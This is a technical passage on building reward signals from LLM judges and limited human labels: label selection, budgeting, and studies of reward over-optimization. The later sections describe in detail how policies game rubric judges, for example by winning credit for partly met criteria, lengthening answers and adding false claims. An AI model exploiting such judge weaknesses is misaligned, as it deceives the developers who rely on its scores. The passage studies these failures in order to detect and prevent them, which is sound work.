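A developer who uses every human label for correction has none left to check the result. With 600 labels, a developer might reasonably use 400 for correction and hold out 200 for testing. The test labels should come from prompts not used for correction, for the same reason as in ordinary training.

A developer can also combine recalibration with prediction-powered training. The developer first fits a map from the judge's answers to human marks, which should raise the correlation and reduce S. Prediction-powered training then corrects any average error left in the recalibrated labels. The two steps should use different human labels, because the map will look too accurate on the labels used to fit it. Cross-fitting wastes fewer labels by using each half to correct a map fitted on the other half.

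When each criterion is marked separately, the number of human labels per criterion matters as much as the total. Suppose a judge's pass rate is 10 percentage points too high on doses and 10 too low on tone. Its overall pass rate could still match the human one, and a single map for all criteria might change almost nothing. Separate maps would correct both errors, but 400 labels spread evenly over 20 criteria leave only 20 for each. Going by Mani and colleagues' figures, choosing a separate λ for each criterion from 20 labels would be risky unless the correlation was well above 0.35. It would be safer to group criteria on which the judge makes similar errors, and to give a larger share of the human labels to the criteria with the most serious consequences.

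## Which responses should people label?

A language-model judge can label every response, but people may only have time to label a small share. Giving people the responses where the judge's confidence is lowest usually finds more of its errors than picking at random, but misses the errors it makes with high confidence. More complex selection rules have had mixed results compared with random selection. It may be more useful to find out which criteria judges handle badly and have people label mostly those.

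Suppose a developer has $3,000, 10,000 responses and a rubric with ten criteria. A human mark costs $2 and a judge's costs $0.01. The judge can mark every response on every criterion for $1,000. That leaves $2,000 for 1,000 human marks, 1% as many as the judge provides.

### Four ways to choose

Random choice is the simplest, and prediction-powered training relies on it to correct the judge's errors.

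A second rule picks responses for which the model's probability of a pass is close to 0.5. For pairwise preferences, the equivalent is to pick near-ties, which *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats as the most informative pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one answer wins with probability p, a label carries p(1 − p) units of information about the score gap, which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when p is 0.9. *CoAct* (2026) compares its own method with this rule and with one that picks prompts by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the language model is about its output. Entropy can be high even when the answers are easy to judge.

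The developer can also ask people to settle disagreements between judges. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of responses and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32%. Settling those disagreements cuts the error rate from 20% to 4%. If the judges share half their errors, as in the example in the section on judges, they disagree on 18% and the error rate falls only to 11%. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends doubtful pairs to a stronger judge instead of a person, which is cheaper but doesn't help with errors that the stronger judge shares.

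The fourth rule uses a model trained to predict where a human label would be most useful. In practice, such models often predict whether the judge is wrong, but a label's value also depends on how common the mistake is. Unless the mistake is isolated, correcting one example can change what the reward model learns about thousands of similar responses.

### Confident mistakes

Suppose the developer uses all 1,000 human marks on the criterion "states the correct dose". The judge's confidence is low for 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, and it marks 400 of those wrongly. Its confidence is high for the other 9,000, and it marks 450 of those wrongly, mostly by passing answers that confidently state a wrong dose. The table shows what people would find on average.

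| Answers that people mark | Judge errors found | Errors found where the judge was sure | Estimated error rate of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 85 | 45 | 8.5% |
| The 1,000 least certain | 400 | 0 | 40% |
| 700 uncertain and 300 certain, each at random | 295 | 15 | 8.5% after weighting |

Labeling the least certain answers finds almost five times as many errors as labeling random ones. But it finds none of the 450 confident errors, so the reward model can still learn to pass wrong doses that sound confident. Choosing answers by the formula p(1 − p) doesn't fix this, because p is the model's own probability. If the judge gives a wrong dose a 95% chance of being right, the formula gives a human label on it almost no value.

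The developer also can't apply the 40% error rate to the other 9,000 answers.

The mixed sample avoids this problem if the developer weights the results by the size of each group, which gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. In a training correction, each human mark on a confident answer would have to stand for 30 answers, and each mark on an uncertain one for about 1.4. The large weights add noise, because about 15 errors among the confident answers would represent 450. But weighting cannot fix a sample that has no confident answers.

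### Does careful choice beat random choice?

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared a selection rule with random choice when training policies with up to 7 billion parameters on pairwise preferences. Reward models and GPT-5 judges, not people, supplied the labels. The rule picked prompts with high entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in a score based on the policy's own probabilities. It didn't consistently improve win rate over random choice, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

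The selection rule did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random choice, some of its harmlessness runs collapsed, and its average benchmark accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points under two of the reward models. Its accuracy hardly changed with the rule. The experiment doesn't test near-ties, because the rule picks the largest gaps. The extra computing time would also matter less if each label cost $2 and had to come from a person.

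Some evidence from real human labels comes from control tasks rather than text. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), no method did better with active selection than with random selection when crowd workers supplied the preferences. The main experiments instead used a program that always preferred the sequence of actions with the higher reward. People are less consistent, and they may disagree most on the pairs a model finds hardest.

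*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for targeted labelling. The method trains a reward model on GPT-4o's preferences for every pair, then subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score. If the difference is negative, the label conflicts with the pattern the reward model learned from the other labels, so it is probably wrong.

The method reverses the most negative labels automatically and asks people to label the next group. It then retrains the reward model, leaving out doubtful judge labels and repeating the human ones so they count for more. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. The improvement per human label was 15.9 times as large as with random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on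 the summaries.

The choice of pairs may explain little of this. The team also ran five rounds with parts of the method switched off.

| Version | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without repeating them or removing doubtful judge labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

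Without the repetition and removal, targeted human labels were barely better than none. The random baseline apparently just replaced some judge labels with human ones, without either step. A fairer test would apply both steps to randomly chosen human labels.

The accuracy that Xu and colleagues report on HH-RLHF is also surprisingly high. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on that dataset's helpfulness preferences, and it correctly predicted only 72.6% of held-out preferences. The labels that Xu and colleagues call human may therefore be more consistent than the original votes.

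This method can miss confident mistakes too. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake on many similar pairs, the reward model learns it and agrees with the wrong labels, so the method treats them as clean. As a safeguard, people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs (fewer than 100 out of 100,000), drawn from those where the reward model and GPT-4o agree strongly. If a mistake affected 2% of the clean-looking pairs, a random check of 100 would miss it 13% of the time.

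### Predicting which marks a judge will get wrong

In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a learned rule on marks for single criteria at the online retailer Wayfair. A photo must meet all eleven yes/no criteria to qualify as a product's main image. The two judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with and without reasoning. A small network learned from Wayfair's human labels to predict whether each judge would be right and whether both would fail.

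The team compared this network with a simpler rule that sends an image to a person when both judges report low confidence. The row for random choice is calculated from the accuracy of the judge with reasoning. Human decisions count as correct by definition.

| Method | Images sent to people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with reasoning | None | 69.3% |
| Random choice | 20.0% | 75.4% |
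| Judges' confidence | 20.0% | 82.0% |
| Learned prediction | 21.7% | 82.8% |

Both rules were clearly better than random choice at correcting decisions, though nobody trained a reward model on the results. The learned rule did slightly better than the confidence rule, but it also sent an extra 1.7% of images to people, which could explain the whole difference. It needed 6,550 labelled images for training, whereas the confidence rule needed labels only to set its threshold. Almost half of the images on which both judges failed still got no human review.

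The results for individual rules are more useful for planning. The two judges were both wrong about the same image on only five of the eleven rules, all subjective. For example, both misjudged whether the product was the main focus in 17.4% of images. They never failed together on the six objective rules, such as the absence of added text. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people can be inconsistent on subjective rules, so some of the judges' apparent failures may be due to unreliable human labels.

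### How Skywork-Reward-V2 divided the work

The largest project here to combine human and judge labels is the one that produced the Skywork reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million for training. They divided the work as follows:

- Language models described each pair, including how objective and controversial the choice was, and wrote guidelines for judging it.
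- People checked these descriptions and labelled a trusted set of pairs. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves.
- Judges labelled further pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.
- Reward models and judges filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help.

In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on the judges' labels and tested it on the human ones. The team then looked for unlabelled pairs similar to those the model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. The number of pairs retrieved depended on p, the model's probability for the response people preferred. It was up to eight when p was 0.5 or lower, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, otherwise. For example, p = 0.6 led to four new pairs, and p = 0.9 led to one. The human labels thus determined which kinds of pairs the judges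 labelled next, with more drawn from those the reward model predicted poorly.

The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide on, which is almost the opposite of picking near-ties. This makes the trusted labels more reliable but provides less evidence about subjective preferences.

In the first round, filtering new pairs with judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the judges' prompts improved the result by 0.9 points over judges without them. A separate experiment compared three ways for human annotators to work.

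| Human labelling | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 |
| With the language models' descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 |
| With the full instructions and tools | 74.2 |

The three groups of annotated pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling could be noise. Good instructions and tools apparently mattered more than having a person label the pair. Because of those instructions and tools, the "human" labels are also partly a product of language models.

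Over eight rounds on an early version of the data, filtering with human guidance raised the score to 79.0, compared with 74.2 for filtering with only judges and the reward model. When the team also reversed labels that the filters marked as wrong, the scores were 83.0 and 74.5, respectively. These results support using people, but the published ablations don't show whether retrieving weak spots helps more than labelling the same number of random pairs.

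The project used fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. Liu and colleagues also suggest splitting $50,000 evenly between 50,000 human labels and 500,000 judge labels. They add several million automated checks at $0.01 each, which would put the plan tens of thousands of dollars over budget.

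### When only two criteria need an expert

In the $3,000 example, suppose only two of the ten criteria need an expert. On each of these, 20% of answers are wrong, and the judge passes 60% of the wrong ones. The table shows how precisely randomly chosen human marks would measure that 60% under three plans.

| Plan for 1,000 human marks | Marks per expert criterion | Marks per other criterion | 95% interval for the 60% |
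|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 100 | 100 | 39–78% |
| Mostly expert criteria | 400 | 25 | 49–70% |
| Only expert criteria | 500 | 0 | 50–69% |

The middle plan is the best of the three. Using the last 200 marks on the expert criteria would barely narrow the interval and would leave the developer with no check on the other eight criteria. If the judge gets 10% of its marks wrong on one of those eight, 25 random checks have a 93% chance of finding at least one error.

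The developer could also split the 400 marks for each expert criterion, with 200 on randomly chosen answers and 200 on answers where judges are uncertain or disagree. The random half alone would give an interval of about 45% to 74%. That loss of precision is reasonable if it helps find more errors, as long as the developer keeps the two halves separate when estimating the judge's error rate.

The advantage of concentrating expert marks on two criteria grows if experts charge more. At $10 a mark, $2,000 would buy 20 expert marks for each of the ten criteria. If other people check the eight easier criteria at $2 a mark, 25 marks for each would cost $400, and the remaining $1,600 would buy 80 expert marks for each of the other two.

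Having the judge mark the two expert criteria as well, at $100 each, can be worthwhile even when it does little for the pass-rate estimate. The marks also give the reward model thousands of extra training examples. In the earlier dose example, if people had marked 100 answers, the judge's marks would add as much precision to the estimate as about 22 more human marks, worth $45 at $2 a mark. If people had marked 400 answers, the judge's marks would add as much as about 87 more human marks, worth $174.

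## Does the learned reward hold up when a policy is trained against it?

A learned reward usually tracks answer quality for only part of a training run. The policy's answers improve along with their scores at first, but later the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimization or reward hacking, and small reward models that output only a number seem especially prone to it.

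Accuracy on held-out labels is a poor guide to when the learned reward will fail under training, because training changes which responses the reward model has to score. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both more common. Some types of overrated response may have been too rare in the labelled data to affect the measured accuracy.

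Where a reward model makes its errors also matters. Suppose one model ranks responses perfectly except that it reverses the order within the better half, and another reverses the order within the worse half. Both get 75% of random pairs right. If we use each model to pick the best of nine responses, the second model's pick is at the 90th percentile of true quality on average, the same as with a perfect ranking, while the first model's pick is only at the 60th.

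### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models that are now several generations old. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized against these smaller models and treated the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the true reward.

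Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, which measures how far the policy has drifted. Two formulas fitted the true reward R:

- Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the damage from over-optimization. With best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at α² / (4β), when d = α / (2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 responses. Halving β would double both d and the true reward at the peak.

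Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α barely depended on the size of the reward model, so training against a small model gave similar early gains but started making the policy worse sooner.

More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same labels instead of one made no difference, while four times as many labels gave a clear improvement. A larger policy gained less from training against the reward model but didn't over-optimize sooner.

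Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a clearer account of the number of labels. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed Kullback–Leibler divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit without more labels. The drift a developer can afford therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

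They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the peak true reward closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons (R² = 0.992). A fit to log M was nearly as good (0.990), and a fit to √M was much worse (0.803). Under the √(log M) fit, each tenfold increase in labels adds slightly less reward than the last, because √(log M) rises by 0.38 from 3,000 to 30,000 labels and by 0.34 from 30,000 to 300,000. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels. But larger label sets also covered more prompts, which may account for some of the improvement. The team also selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy.

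Other work found the same rise and fall in different settings. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar curve for rubric rewards on tasks unlike those used in training.

### Accuracy among the best responses

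Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors in scoring the best responses cause most over-optimization. If training maximizes the reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(u/τ), where u is the response's score. With scores from 0 to 1 and τ = 0.1, this factor is 148 times as large for a response that scores 1 as for one that scores 0.5, so errors among low-scoring responses hardly matter.

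The theory assumes that equally good responses always get the same score, so it doesn't cover reward models that favour a longer response over an equally good short one.

GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong responses and added criteria to separate them. For example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging. GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics during training. The table shows how often each rubric matched GPT-4.1's preferences, and how policies trained on medical prompts performed. Ties count as wrong, so an accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

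| Rubric | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one pair from a stronger model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four pairs from the stronger model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
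| Revised with four pairs from several strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Policies generally improved as accuracy on the strong pairs rose, except that the last row has slightly lower accuracy than the row above but a better policy. In longer runs, policies trained with the first three kinds of rubric peaked early and declined quickly. The last kind delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The HealthBench scores are better evidence than the win rates because they rest on physicians' criteria, while GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates.

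A developer training a small reward model should therefore include strong responses in both the training data and the test, though that may not be enough. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 responses from other, stronger sources to 5,000 from the policy, a Bradley–Terry reward model did not guide the policy any better. The model may have learned superficial features of the stronger responses.

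### Finding the source of the failure

If the policy's scores rise but its answers don't improve, the small model may be predicting its labeller badly, the labeller may be marking criteria wrongly, or the rubric may omit something important. A developer can find out which by taking late-training responses and collecting three marks on each criterion:

- the small reward model's score
- a fresh mark from the judge that labelled the training data, with the same prompt
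- a fresh mark from a qualified person who sees neither of the others

These marks can't show what the rubric leaves out, because all three follow it. The developer should therefore also have people compare the late answers with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts, without seeing the rubric. The table gives invented results for one criterion. By every measure, 60% of the starting policy's answers passed it.

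| Late-training answers | Small model at fault | Judge at fault | Rubric at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, according to the reward model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pass, according to the judge | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Pass, according to people | 65% | 65% | 90% |
| Preferred to the starting policy's answer, without the rubric | 55% | 55% | 35% |

Several failures can occur together. If the three pass rates were 90%, 80% and 65%, the small model would account for 10 points of overestimation and the judge for 15. The remaining 5 points above the original 60% would be real improvement on the criterion. The developer should also compare the marks answer by answer, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. With 200 answers, a pass rate of 65% is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

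If people supplied the training labels, new marks from the same kind of labeller should replace the judge's marks, and an expert panel should provide the human check.

Gao and colleagues treated the labeller's score as the truth, so their experiment covers only the small model's errors. They point out that labels can also differ from what people want, which would cause more over-optimization.

### Errors by the judge and omissions in the rubric

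*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines the judge's errors and the rubric's omissions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts. A judge, not a small reward model, marked every response against a rubric for that prompt.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the training judges' marks. On responses from the untrained policy, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

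Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the share of criteria the training judge had begun to pass that all three panel members failed. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medicine and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% on medicine and 19–28% on science. GPT-4o-mini had looked fairly accurate before training, but by the end it was wrong about most of the criteria it newly passed.

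The share could also rise if real improvements ran out while the judge kept making random errors, but HealthBench scores support the view that the policy got worse. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of the errors, the judge passed a criterion with several requirements when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related topic or idea in place of the precise claim. Splitting such criteria into single requirements should reduce the first kind of error. StepFun's rule of giving no credit for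 partial satisfaction helps only if the judge detects that a requirement is unmet.

Using a better judge didn't fix the problems with the rubrics. On the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

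About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% went to accuracy checks or to things an answer should avoid. The policy's answers became much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics and these changes only as a correlation. The reference marks came from models, and each setting had only one training run. Still, the judges preferred the shorter answers, which is notable because judges usually favour long ones.

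Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to a judge. This lets researchers see when exploitation begins and test whether a monitoring agent can detect it from the training logs.

### Fresh labels, ensembles and limits on drift

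A developer can correct the small model's errors most directly by labelling the policy's current answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate what this might gain in reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward rises by

β d log k

Four rounds would add about 1.39βd. The team didn't test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If the developer uses human labels to correct a judge, some of those labels also need to cover the current policy's outputs, because the judge's errors may have changed.

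An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores the developer combines. If three models score a response 8, 8 and 3, the average is 6.3, but a cautious developer might use the minimum, 3. Earlier studies that Aouad and colleagues cite found that ensembles reduce over-optimization but don't eliminate it. Running several small models still takes little compute, but the models can share errors, as panels of judges can, especially if they were trained on the same labels or use the same frozen backbone.

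Developers also often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, this worked like stopping training early. The policy took longer to drift a given distance, but its true reward at that distance was no higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Stopping early requires a measure other than the training reward, which kept rising to nearly the end of every run in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Fresh human marks would serve, and the team also proposes a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer calculates

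Δ = average per token of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt and rubric)]

A Δ near zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in view. In each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when the reward did. Since Δ depends on the rubric, it probably can't detect a problem the rubric omits.

Changing the rubric is another option. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the policy can't keep optimizing for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix defects in the rubric before training starts.

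### Updating the reward model from written feedback

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested repeated updates to the reward. In the main setting, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, critiquing each story and then scoring it. A second copy of Qwen3-8B supplied the reward between updates.

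The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method recovered, where 100% is the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. That training took on the order of 100,000 expert grades.

| Reward from Qwen3-8B | Improvement recovered | Reduction in expert grades |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the expert's instructions | 8% | Not applicable |
| Prompted with rubrics based on expert feedback | Up to 35% | About 50 times |
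| Fine-tuned on critiques and scores, small budgets | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
| Fine-tuned on critiques and scores, large budget | 100% | 3 times |

The fine-tuned versions wrote a critique before giving a score. The team also trained a reward model that output only a number, using the large budget of 20,000 expert scores at the start and 10,000 more at each update. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but each time the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps.

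This is a serious warning for small reward models. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, though, because the stronger version learned from critiques as well as scores and also used more computation per judgment. The scores were for whole stories, so a model that scores narrow criteria might hold up longer when a policy is trained against it.

The reward model learned as much from critiques alone as from critiques with scores, so human experts might not need to give scores. But even the smallest budget was 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 would take a person 500 hours.

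In the second setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. Fine-tuning recovered the full improvement with a tenth of the expert grades, while rubrics based on expert feedback did no better than the original prompt. Both settings had only one or two runs per method, and a language model may be more consistent than human experts.

### Training without a reward model

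*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes both the reward model and the judge from training. The method relies on a model answering much better when it is given the rubric. On medical prompts, adding the rubric raised the scores of four Qwen models by 43 to 46 points out of 100.

The method uses two copies of the same model. The student sees only the prompt and writes an answer. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, sees the prompt and the rubric, and gives its own probabilities for every next token in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing

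L = (1/T) Σₜ D(student's probabilities at token t, teacher's probabilities at token t)

where T is the number of tokens and D is a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The student gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

Rubric scores rose by an average of 6.1 points on medicine and 4.9 on science. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5, and needed about 1.0 million judge calls for medicine and 1.6 million for science. Rezaei and colleagues consider these results a tie. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, judge-based training matched self-distillation on medicine and scored higher on science (39.2 versus 35.9).

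The team also had a language model check the medical claims in one model's answers to HealthBench questions.

| Policy | Claims per answer | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| Self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge | 38.4 | 45.1% |

Answers contained roughly 5 false claims each before training, 9 after self-distillation and 17 after judge-based training. The increase was smaller with self-distillation, but it still occurred without the judge. The teacher still follows a rubric that may reward coverage more than accuracy.

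The student also can't learn anything from the teacher beyond what the starting model does when it sees the rubric. It recovered only about 20% of the teacher's advantage on the main medical test and 11% on the scientific one. The method doesn't learn from marks, so expert labels could improve it only by improving the rubric. The experiments don't compare it with a small reward model trained on such labels.
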